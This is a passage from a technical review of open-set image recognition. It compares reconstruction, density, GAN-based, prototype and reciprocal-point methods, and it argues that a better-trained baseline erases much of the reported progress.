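C2AE's wrong-label task discourages indiscriminate copying, but it trains only on known classes. The decoder is trained to reconstruct a truck badly when it is labelled "ship", but gets no such training on an unknown class such as a bicycle. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) tested C2AE with all 200 TinyImageNet classes as known and four other datasets as unknown. Its average AUROC was 74.8%, slightly below the 75.4% of plain MSP and far below the 88.4% from using the distance to the nearest training example in feature space. They built their version on the features of an existing classifier,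 so the original design might do somewhat better, but a method designed for rejection should at least match MSP on house numbers and handwritten digits.

Diffusion models offer a different way to prevent copying. These models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they can also restore a picture after someone has deliberately damaged it. To score an input $x$, a system mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$,

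$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

lets a diffusion model trained on the known classes remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. With $a$ at 0.99 the bicycle is still plainly visible, and almost any good denoiser will restore it. With $a$ at 0.01 hardly anything of it is left, so the model will draw some vehicle or other, but it will also turn a particular red lorry into a different lorry. A useful score needs a noise level between these extremes, and the right level probably differs between a truck-like bus and a bee.

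Masked-image models hide patches of the picture and predict them from the rest. They face the same trade-off, because a model can easily fill in a small hidden patch of a bicycle wheel from the visible part of the wheel without identifying the object. Both approaches prevent the model from simply copying its input, but the more basic problem remains that a model good at restoring images in general will also restore unfamiliar ones.

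### Likelihoods that favour the wrong images

A generative model can also estimate how probable an input is, which seems a more principled score than the error of a copy. Normalizing flows are well suited to this because they compute the probability density exactly. A flow is a network $f$ that can run backwards without losing information. It turns an image into a list of numbers that should follow a simple distribution $p_z$, such as a bell curve in every dimension:

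$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The system rejects inputs with low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that rejecting unknown images by their density under a generative model can fail badly. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on images of house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

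| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Over the 3,072 values of a picture, the gap of 1.08 bits per value adds up to a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers. Histograms showed that the whole set had shifted, so a few odd pictures cannot explain the gap. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, had the same problem, and stopping training early did not prevent it.

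A model can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to its training data even when it describes the training data perfectly. For example, if the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1, the unfamiliar values sit near the peak. Their average log-density is then about 0.5 higher per measurement, which adds up to about 1,500 over 3,072 independent measurements. The training data spread over a huge region of moderate density and almost never land at the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar explanation for a restricted kind of flow. They attributed the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

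Rejecting high densities instead of low ones would not fix this. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, the model gave CIFAR-10 pictures lower likelihoods than house numbers, so a rule that rejects high densities would not have rejected them.

*Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied the flow to features instead of pixels. In its system, OpenHybrid, an encoder passes 512 features to both a classifier and a flow, and all three are trained together. The system rejects inputs to which the flow assigns low density, and the classifier labels the rest. On the standard CIFAR-10 splits, OpenHybrid reached an AUROC of 95.0%, while a related system that applied its flow to the raw images reached 58.3%. With all of CIFAR-10 as known and house numbers as unknown, OpenHybrid reached 99.8%, so the reversal no longer occurred.

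Zhang and colleagues got better results when they trained the encoder, classifier and flow together. When they trained the encoder and classifier first and froze them before adding the flow, the F-measure on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.5% to 79.1%. They suspected that during joint training the encoder learns to arrange several classes in a way that suits the flow's single bell curve, but they could not prove it.

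OpenHybrid models the density of the features rather than of the image, so training can raise the density simply by shrinking the features. Shrinking all 512 tenfold would multiply the density by $10^{512}$ without making anything easier to recognise. Only the classification loss counteracts this, by keeping the classes distinguishable. It does not preserve details that set a bicycle apart from every vehicle, so good results in these tests do not guarantee that the reversal never returns.

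### Blending known classes into new ones

When training data has no examples of unknown classes, a generative model might supply them. Most such methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other, so the generated images gradually become more realistic.

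The GAN in G-OpenMax, Ge and colleagues' extension of OpenMax, also receives a class label. During training, the label for an automobile among the four vehicles is (1, 0, 0, 0). After training, G-OpenMax gives the generator mixed labels such as (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), which produces an image between an automobile and a truck. It keeps the image if an ordinary classifier does not assign it to the class with the largest share of the mixture, here automobile. The images it keeps become training examples for an extra "unknown" class, and OpenMax then runs on the enlarged network.

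G-OpenMax's filter checks for disagreement rather than novelty. If the mixture happens to look exactly like a truck, the classifier labels it a truck, but G-OpenMax still labels it "unknown".

Generating examples of unknown classes worked fairly well on handwriting. A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced some shapes resembling 8 and 9, and G-OpenMax recognised unknown characters nearly 10 percentage points more often than OpenMax. On ImageNet, Ge and colleagues found no obvious improvement over OpenMax. Some of the generated mixtures had implausible colours and shapes, and others looked like a single class. New digits are largely rearrangements of the strokes in known ones, whereas blending known objects such as airplanes and ships does not produce a new one such as a porcupine.

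### Pushing a known image across the boundary

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, started from real images instead of mixed labels. Their method, which later papers call OSRCI, looks for the smallest change that would stop a picture from belonging to any known class. An encoder $E$ compresses a training picture $x$, and gradient descent then searches for a nearby description $z$ whose generated image $G(z)$ gets low logits from an ordinary classifier $C$:

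$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \lVert z - E(x) \rVert^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{C(G(z))_i}\Big)$$

The distance term keeps the new image similar to the original. The logarithm penalizes the image for looking like a known class, with the logit of "unknown" fixed at zero. For the ordinary car from the first example, with logits of 7, 5, 2 and −6, the penalty is 7.13. If a change at a squared distance of 4 lowers all four logits to −3, the penalty falls to 0.18 and the total falls from 7.13 to 4.18, so the changed image is preferable. The implied probability of "unknown" rises from 0.08% to 83%.

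Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images per experiment, labelled them all "unknown" and trained a new classifier with one extra class. Its AUROC was 91.0% on SVHN, compared with 88.6% for MSP, and 69.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.7% for MSP. The standard deviation across the five CIFAR-10 splits was 3.8 points for both methods. That mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the splits, so the two-point gain, though small, could still be consistent across them. Their version of G-OpenMax scored 67.5% on CIFAR-10, no better than MSP.

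The objective suggests why the gain was modest. It counts an image as unknown when the ordinary classifier gives it low logits, but a threshold on the maximum logit would already reject such images. The most useful training examples would be unknown images with high logits, like the close-up bicycle with an automobile logit of 8, and the search moves away from these. The new classifier can still learn a tighter boundary from the generated images, but it shares the old classifier's weakness on unknown images with high logits.

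*Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) argues that generating the unknown classes is impossible in open-set recognition because there could be infinitely many of them. Instead, it keeps an input's other traits and swaps in each known class in turn, much as C2AE does, to see how the input would look as a member of that class. ARPL mainly reshapes the feature space during training, but it also adds generated "confusing" samples.

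### A discriminator chosen with real unknowns

The discriminator of a GAN already separates real examples of the known classes from other things, so its output could serve directly as the rejection score. Earlier attempts had mostly failed. If the generator becomes perfect, its images are indistinguishable from known ones, and even the best possible discriminator gives each image a 50% probability of being real. Long before then, the discriminator may spot the generator's current mistakes well but fail to recognize other kinds of unknown input.

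Kong and Ramanan's solution was to save the discriminator at many points during training and pick the version that best separated known images from a small set of real unknown ones. Their full objective is

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\log(1 - D(\bar{x}))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is known. The middle term trains the discriminator on real outliers. A version called OpenGAN-0 leaves this term out and uses real unknown examples only to choose the discriminator. The generator can produce either images or feature vectors like those of an existing classifier.

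On the standard splits, OpenGAN-0 with features reached an AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on TinyImageNet. These figures are too favourable to compare with the others, because Kong and Ramanan used the same validation images, including the same unknown classes, both to choose the discriminator and to measure its AUROC. This benefits OpenGAN more than MSP, because OpenGAN's discriminator is unstable and is chosen from many saved versions, while MSP involves no such choice.

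Their second experiment is fairer. All TinyImageNet classes were known, and the unknown images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. OpenGAN-0 averaged 98.0% over the 12 combinations in which the discriminator was chosen on one of these datasets and tested on another. Training on the real outliers as well gave the same average, while an ordinary two-way classifier trained on the outliers without a generator scored 89%. The examples used for selection evidently don't need to look much like the unknown images used for testing, at least when both differ strongly from the known images. No test of this kind covered unknown classes from the same dataset, which are harder to reject.

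Most of the advantage also seems to come from working with features. A mixture of bell curves fitted to the known features averaged 94.5% without any generated examples. In a further experiment, Kong and Ramanan replaced the reconstruction error of another GAN with its discriminator and raised AUROC on SVHN from 82.2% to 88.0%. Keeping the reconstruction error but reconstructing features instead of pixels raised AUROC to 97.6%.

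Generating realistic images did little to help reject unknown classes on Cityscapes, where the unknown inputs are pixels of objects outside the 19 labelled classes. A generator of image patches matched the colours and tones of real streets, but its discriminator scored only 54.9%. The version that generated features instead scored 70.9%, slightly below the 72.1% of MSP. The training patches closest to its generated features often showed bridges or the backs of traffic signs, which belong to none of the known classes. Adding real unlabelled objects to the training raised its score to 88.5%, while training with those objects and no generated examples gave 86.1%.

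### The published figures side by side

The table lists AUROC figures on the standard splits from papers published between 2018 and 2021. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use 10 and 50 classes from CIFAR-100, respectively, as the unknown classes.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.8% | 88.6% | 67.7% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| G-OpenMax (Neal and colleagues' version) | 98.4% | 89.6% | 67.5% | 82.7% | 81.9% | 58.0% |
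| OSRCI | 98.8% | 91.0% | 69.9% | 83.8% | 82.7% | 58.6% |
| CROSR | 99.1% | 89.9% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 58.9% |
| C2AE | 98.9% | 92.2% | 89.5% | 95.5% | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| OpenHybrid | 99.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 79.3% |
| OpenGAN-0 (features) | 99.9% | 98.8% | 97.3% | – | – | 90.7% |

The table's rows come from different experiments, so the rise of almost 30 points on CIFAR-10 in three years may not reflect better methods alone. Oza and Patel copied the figures for the older methods from Neal and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues listed them again, so the MSP score is still the one obtained with a small network in 2018. Kong and Ramanan, who trained a ResNet-18 as their classifier, list MSP at 75.7% on CIFAR-10 and OpenMax at 81.1%, while the earlier tables list OpenMax at 69.5%. If the classifier accounts for that difference, a better one raised OpenMax's score by about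 12 points, several times what OSRCI gained from its generated images.

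## Can training leave room in feature space for unknown classes?

A rejection score depends on the features that training produces, so some researchers have changed the training. They try to keep each known class in a small region of feature space so that pictures of unknown classes are more likely to fall outside these regions.

### Separate but spread out

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Suppose a network knows only cars and trucks and gives a car the logits (7, 5). The cross-entropy is 0.13, and it would be the same at (107, 105) because it depends only on the gap between the two logits. Widening the gap in favour of the correct class always lowers the loss, so (20, −20) has a lower loss than either. Cross-entropy therefore moves cars to the correct side of a boundary but does not gather them in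 one place.

OpenMax and similar methods measure how far an input lies from the average of a class. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) trained a network with cross-entropy on trains, buses and bicycles. The three classes spread out so much in feature space that they were hard to tell apart from pictures of bears and possums, which the network had not been trained on.

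### Pulling each class towards a point

The simplest remedy is to give each class a prototype, a point in feature space that represents it, and add the squared distance from that point to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} = \lVert f(x) - m_y \rVert^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector and $m_y$ is the prototype of the correct class. In most of the prototype methods that Sun and Dong (2023) review in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, the network learns the prototypes along with the features. The distance to the nearest prototype can serve as the rejection score, on the assumption that inputs from unknown classes have features far from every prototype.

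Miller and colleagues fixed the points in advance. Their method, class anchor clustering (CAC), places each class's anchor on its own axis of the logit space, 10 units from the origin. If $d_j$ is the distance to the anchor of class $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAC}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda\, d_y$$

The first term is cross-entropy applied to distances, which brings the picture closer to the correct anchor than to the others. The second term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$, pulls the picture towards the correct anchor. With anchors at (10, 0) for cars and (0, 10) for trucks, the loss is 0.64 for a car at (7, 5) and 14.9 for a car at (107, 105).

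Miller and colleagues also trained the same network with only parts of the loss. On TinyImageNet, AUROC was 71.7% with the first term alone and 77.2% with both. Center loss, an older face-recognition method that adds a distance term to cross-entropy, reached 76.5%. Letting the network learn the anchors lowered CAC's score slightly, to 76.4%, and this drop grew with the number of known classes.

Compact classes don't guarantee a compact accepted region, because the region also depends on how the classifier scores points. CAC multiplies the distance to each anchor by one minus a softmax-style share, which is close to 1 when that anchor is clearly the nearest. Lower scores mean more familiar. The car at (7, 5) scores 0.34. A point at (100, −90) is 127 units from the automobile anchor, but the truck anchor is 14 units farther away, so the point scores 0.0001 and CAC accepts it more readily than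 the car.

Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, analyse a score without this problem. The score is the distance to the nearest prototype divided by the average distance to the others. They prove that the accepted region always lies inside balls around the prototypes. If the prototypes are equally spaced and the threshold is 0.2, each ball's radius is at most a quarter of the spacing.

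They also prove that the share of unknown inputs the system accepts falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, if unknown features are equally likely to point in any direction. In a simulation with four classes, the system accepted 10.5% of unknown inputs in three dimensions, 0.9% in five and none of 5,000 in eight. Real networks can violate this assumption, because training on the known classes favours certain directions and the features of unknown images may also point in them. In tests on CIFAR and medical images, the ratio score usually did worse than scores based on logits or nearest neighbours.

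### Pushing each class away from a point

In *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020) objected that prototypes describe only the known classes and may end up where unknown ones land. Their method, reciprocal point learning (RPL), learns a point $P^k$ for each class $k$ that stands for everything outside that class. The farther a picture is from $P^k$, the more probable class $k$ becomes. With one reciprocal point per class, the probability and the loss are

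$$p_k = \frac{e^{d_k}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}, \quad d_k = \lVert f(x) - P^k \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RPL}} = -\log p_y + \lambda\,(d_y - R_y)^2$$

The second term of the loss keeps the members of a class at about the same distance from their reciprocal point. The network also learns the square of that distance, $R_y$. The rejection score is the largest of the distances $d_k$.

Suppose the features have two dimensions and the reciprocal points are (−1, 0) for automobiles, (0, −1) for trucks, (1, 0) for airplanes and (0, 1) for ships. The table gives the squared distances for three pictures.

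| Picture | Features | Automobile | Truck | Airplane | Ship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (3, 0) | 16 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Bicycle | (0.5, 0) | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Close-up bicycle | (5, 0) | 36 | 26 | 16 | 26 | 36 |

The classifier gives the car a 99.5% probability of being an automobile. Moving it out to (4, 0) would lower the first term of the loss by only 0.004. If $R_y$ is 16 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the second term would rise from 0 to 8.1, so training leaves the car where it is.

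RPL assumes that unknown classes land in the middle, near the reciprocal points, as the first bicycle does. Its second term limits where training pictures lie, but the system can still accept pictures beyond that limit because the score keeps rising with distance. The close-up bicycle lies farther out than the car, so it scores as more familiar.

Chen and colleagues tested RPL on Air-300, their collection of photographs of 180 known and 120 unknown aircraft types. All methods used the same network. AUROC was 77.1% for softmax, 79.1% for prototypes and 83.1% for RPL. Without the second term, RPL fell to 64.6%, so most of its benefit came from limiting the distances. On a version of ImageNet where many classes have few examples, softmax reached 53.3% and RPL 55.1%, both barely better than chance.

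### An angular term and confusing samples

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, changed the distance so that direction matters too. In this version, ARPL, with $m$ feature dimensions,

$$d_k = \frac{1}{m}\lVert f(x) - P^k \rVert^2 - f(x) \cdot P^k$$

The dot product is negative when a picture and a reciprocal point lie in opposite directions, so subtracting it increases $d_k$. For the car above, the first part gives 8 for automobile and 5 for truck. Subtracting the dot product raises the automobile value to 11 and leaves the truck value at 5, so automobile's lead grows from 3 to 6.

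ARPL also replaces RPL's second term with $\max(\frac{1}{m}\lVert f(x) - P^y \rVert^2 - R, 0)$, which penalises only pictures whose features are too far from $P^y$. The limit $R$ is soft because the network learns it, and this penalty can only push it up.

An extended version, ARPL+CS, adds "confusing samples" made by a GAN. The generator learns to make images that pass for real training images but are about equally far from all the reciprocal points. The classifier then learns to keep these samples equally far from those points, so that it favours no class.

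Many networks rescale their features by the average and spread of each training batch, and these statistics differ between real and generated images. ARPL+CS therefore calculates them separately for the two kinds of image. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknown ones, adding generated images raised AUROC from 93.2% to 96.6%, but without the separate statistics it lowered AUROC to 90.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the unknown classes, the full method gained only 0.6 points, so the generated images helped mainly with unknown images that look very different from the known ones.

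### Reserving an output for unknown classes

*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) introduces PROSER, a method that adds an extra output, called a placeholder, to a trained classifier. PROSER fine-tunes the network so that the placeholder's logit is second only to the correct class's for every image from a known class. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a second cross-entropy that removes the correct class and treats the placeholder as the right answer.

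For the car with logits of 7, 5, 2 and −6, a placeholder logit of 2 gives losses of 0.14 and 3.10. Raising the placeholder logit to 6 gives losses of 0.41 and 0.33, a much lower total. For a bicycle, every known class is wrong, so the placeholder should have the highest logit.

PROSER also averages the hidden features of two pictures from different classes, with random weights, and trains the network to label the result "unknown". Zhou and colleagues mix hidden features because a mixture of raw pixels might resemble a third known class. Mixing assumes that unknown classes lie between known ones, which may not be true of a bicycle. A pickup does lie halfway between automobile and truck, so PROSER could learn to reject it by mistake.

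PROSER's extra output barely reduced closed-set accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 92.8% for an ordinary network to 92.6%. When Zhou and colleagues added cropped ImageNet pictures as unknown inputs, PROSER's F-measure was 84.9%, compared with 63.9% for softmax.

### A yes-or-no output for each class

A network can make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class instead of using softmax. The sigmoid function turns each logit $l$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-l})$, independently of the other logits. If a bicycle has logits of −1, −2, −3 and −5, softmax gives the top class 66%, while the sigmoids give 27%, 12%, 5% and 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the network rejects the bicycle because all four sigmoid probabilities are too low.

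*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) classifies text documents using one output per known class, each trained to separate that class from all the other known ones. The system rejects a document if every probability is below its class's threshold. To set a threshold, DOC measures how far the probabilities of a class's own training documents typically fall short of 1. The threshold is 1 minus three times this shortfall, or 0.5 if that is higher. For example, a typical shortfall of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.7.

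Shu and colleagues trained on 5 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested on all 20. The average F-measure was 82.3% for DOC with fitted thresholds, 75.9% for DOC with all thresholds set to 0.5, and 35.7% for OpenMax. With 15 known topics, the fixed thresholds did slightly better than the fitted ones (87.4% against 86.2%). The results probably understate OpenMax's performance, since Shu and colleagues left its tail size at the default of 20 instead of tuning it.

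For each known class, DOC assumes that an unknown document looks more like the other known classes than like that one. Each class's sigmoid draws a flat boundary through the last layer's features and accepts everything on one side, however far away. Raising the threshold only shifts the boundary. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) replaces the single layer of sigmoids with a small network for each class, which can learn a curved boundary.

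### How large were the gains?

The table gives the AUROC figures that the image papers published for the standard splits.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (2018 figures) | 88.6% | 67.7% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| CAC | 94.1% | 80.1% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| RPL | 93.4% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| RPL, larger network | 96.8% | 90.1% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 80.9% |
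| PROSER | 94.3% | 89.1% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 69.3% |
| ARPL | 96.3% | 90.1% | 96.5% | 94.3% | 76.2% |
| ARPL+CS | 96.7% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 78.2% |

All four papers reused the 2018 MSP figures, and the ARPL paper contains further evidence that these are too low. Its second comparison includes a softmax baseline retrained with cross-entropy, which reached an area under the OSCR curve of 83.8% on CIFAR-10. This area cannot exceed AUROC, so the retrained baseline's AUROC was at least 83.8%, about 16 points above the reused figure. Different class splits may explain some of the gap.

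In that fairer comparison, ARPL's area under the OSCR curve on CIFAR-10 was 86.6%, a lead of 2.8 points instead of the 22 in the table. On TinyImageNet the lead was 1.5 points, smaller than the standard deviation across splits, which was 3.3 points for ARPL and 5.1 for softmax. Vaze and colleagues later found that a better-trained baseline could match ARPL.

Other copied figures are also unreliable. For C2AE, the method that reconstructs an image under each known label, the CAC and PROSER papers list 71.1% on CIFAR-10, while the RPL and ARPL papers list 89.5%. PROSER's score is 18 points above the first figure and just below the second.

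### Margin and contrastive losses

Another family of losses ignores the length of the feature vector and uses only its direction. One of them, ArcFace, comes from face recognition, and *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) applies it to plankton images. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between a picture's features and the direction of class $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ArcFace}} = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

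The constant $s$ sets the scale, and $m$ is a margin that makes training harder. Suppose a picture is 40° from its own class and 65° from the next, with a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°. The loss treats the picture as if it were 69° from its own class, so training keeps pulling it closer. The plankton system then compares each new image with a gallery of known examples and rejects it if none is similar enough. This assumes that the features of unknown species point in a different direction from those of every example in the gallery.

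Contrastive losses compare pictures with each other, pulling features of the same class together and pushing the rest apart. *SphOR* (2025) instead pulls each picture's features towards a point for its class on a sphere. The class points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the sphere's centre. *SphOR* also trains on mixup images, which blend two pictures and their labels. Its loss places these blends between the class points, on the assumption that unknown classes will look similarly ambiguous.

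Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, show that several of these losses have the same two parts. For SphOR they are

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_k S_k \lVert z - \mu_k \rVert^2 + \log \sum_j e^{-\lVert z - \mu_j \rVert^2 / 2\tau}$$

where $z$ is the picture's position on the sphere, $\mu_k$ the point for class $k$, $S_k$ the weight of that class in the label and $\tau$ a constant. The first part pulls the picture towards its class, and the second pushes it away from all the class points. When the label names a single class, the two parts add up to cross-entropy on features of fixed length, so SphOR is closer to ordinary training than it looks.

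Bahavan and colleagues provide a fairer comparison than the older tables. They trained the same kind of network three times with each method and tested on bird species, aircraft types and car models. The table shows AUROC, with MSP as the score, on the unknown classes that most resemble the known ones.

| Training loss | Uses mixup | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | not stated | 68.4% | 75.1% | 79.5% |
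| SupCon (contrastive) | no | 68.8% | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| SphOR without mixup | no | 70.1% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| ConOSR (contrastive) | yes | 70.6% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| SphOR | yes | 72.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

Without mixup, the special losses beat cross-entropy on birds but not on aircraft or cars. Adding mixup raised SphOR's scores by 2 to 4 points on all three. Much of the advantage may therefore come from mixup's blended images, which would also be easy to use with cross-entropy. On unknown classes that were easier to tell apart, SphOR's lead over cross-entropy was larger, at 7.6 points for birds and 7.5 for aircraft.

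*SmoothOperator* adjusts label smoothing, which moves part of each label's weight from the correct class to the others. It smooths more for pictures that the network already classifies confidently and less for those close to a competing class, to pull them more strongly towards their own. Adding it to SphOR changed AUROC with MSP by between −0.1 and +1.1 points on six tests.

### Correcting overconfidence after training

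Two recent methods leave the loss unchanged and try to detect unknown inputs that a trained network accepts with high confidence. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the network's weights and measure how much its output changes. They expect larger changes for known inputs than for unknown ones. Their results aren't comparable with the others here, because they chose settings using examples of the unknown classes and trained part of the system on unlabelled test inputs.

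In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) check whether the predicted class has enough evidence of its own to accept the input, instead of applying one threshold to a single score. They choose the method's settings using only known examples. The method substantially reduced confident acceptance of unknown birds, aircraft and ImageNet objects without wrongly rejecting more known inputs. They also found that a stronger network can make such confident mistakes more common.

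## Does a more accurate classifier reject unknown classes better?

The methods so far add something to an ordinary classifier, such as a fitted tail, a generator or a new loss. A simpler option is to train the ordinary classifier better. Vaze and colleagues found that, on the standard tests, the networks that labelled known classes most accurately also tended to reject unknown ones best. This was not guaranteed, because a network that fits its known classes very closely might lose the general features that reveal a new one.

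### Accuracy plotted against AUROC

Vaze and colleagues trained the small network common in the OSR literature in three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy (using MSP as the score), with ARPL, and with ARPL+CS, which adds generated "confusing samples". They ran each method on five class splits per dataset and plotted closed-set accuracy against AUROC. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean all the points lie on a rising straight line.

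Differences between datasets probably account for much of this correlation. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell apart from unseen digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Accuracy and AUROC would therefore correlate somewhat even if better training did not improve rejection. Within TinyImageNet, the MSP baseline's standard deviation across the five splits was 4.8 points for accuracy but only 1.4 for AUROC. Vaze and colleagues also found the trend less clear at very high accuracy, either because AUROC has little room left to rise or because the link weakens.

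A larger test used networks from five families, all pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The unknown images came from 1,000 "hard" classes that are close in meaning to the known ones and 1,000 "easy" classes that are less similar. Across all the networks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard classes and 0.63 on the easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 on the hard classes and 1.00 on the easy ones. ResNets share a basic design and differ mainly in size, so this is good evidence that larger networks of the same kind are better at both classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones.

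The vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not fit the trend. However, its developers had trained it on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes labelled examples of the "unknown" classes, before fine-tuning it on the 1,000 known ones. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the architecture.

### Retraining the baseline

Vaze and colleagues then improved the plain classifier step by step. The table shows their results on TinyImageNet. Every row after the first uses MLS as the score. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

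| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Area under OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, randomly cropped images, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% | 51.4% |
| Same training, MLS | 64.3% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
| 200 epochs, learning rate lowered gradually | 77.7% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Random image distortions (RandAugment) added | 79.8% | 76.6% | 67.3% |
| 600 epochs, learning rate reset twice | 82.5% | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing added | 84.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
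| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

Across all the settings Vaze and colleagues tried, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93. This is more convincing than the 0.95 above because the dataset stays the same. They chose the strength of the distortions and label smoothing by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, so they did not tune either to the unknown classes.

Accuracy and AUROC do not rise in proportion, though. Doubling the training time and changing the schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Warm-up and label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.8 points of AUROC. Some changes evidently help rejection in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Label smoothing was useful only on TinyImageNet.

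Most papers listed an MSP figure of 57.7% for TinyImageNet, which came from a network that Neal and colleagues had trained for only 30 epochs. Training for 100 epochs was enough to raise it to 68.9%, still using MSP. The next table compares published AUROC figures with those from the full recipe, without combining networks.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
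|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, published | 97.8% | 88.6% | 67.7% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| MSP, retrained | 98.6% | 96.0% | 90.1% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| MLS, retrained | 99.3% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 83.0% |
| OSRCI, published | 98.8% | 91.0% | 69.9% | 83.8% | 82.7% | 58.6% |
| OSRCI, retrained | 98.5% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 62.6% |
| ARPL+CS, published | 99.7% | 96.7% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 95.1% | 78.2% |
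| ARPL+CS, retrained | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 82.5% |

Better training raised MSP by an average of 13.9 points over the six tests, and switching from MSP to MLS added another 1.7. In the published results, ARPL+CS was 20.5 points ahead of MSP on TinyImageNet. After retraining, ARPL+CS was half a point behind the plain network with MLS on that test, and over all six tests the two differed by 0.03 points on average. ARPL+CS also took three times as long to train on TinyImageNet.

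OSRCI, which trains on generated images of unknown classes, had beaten the published MSP figures on every test. When Vaze and colleagues retrained both methods, OSRCI lost to MSP on every test. They improved only OSRCI's final classifier, so a better generator might reduce its deficit.

These results undermine many earlier claims of progress. New methods often had their own learning-rate schedules, networks and image distortions, but were compared with an undertrained baseline. Many papers didn't report closed-set accuracy, so readers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the new idea or from a better classifier. The ideas may still have been useful. OpenHybrid's published AUROC of 95.0% on CIFAR-10 is higher than anything in the table, although Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, perhaps because its training used about ten times as many epochs and batches ten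 times as large.

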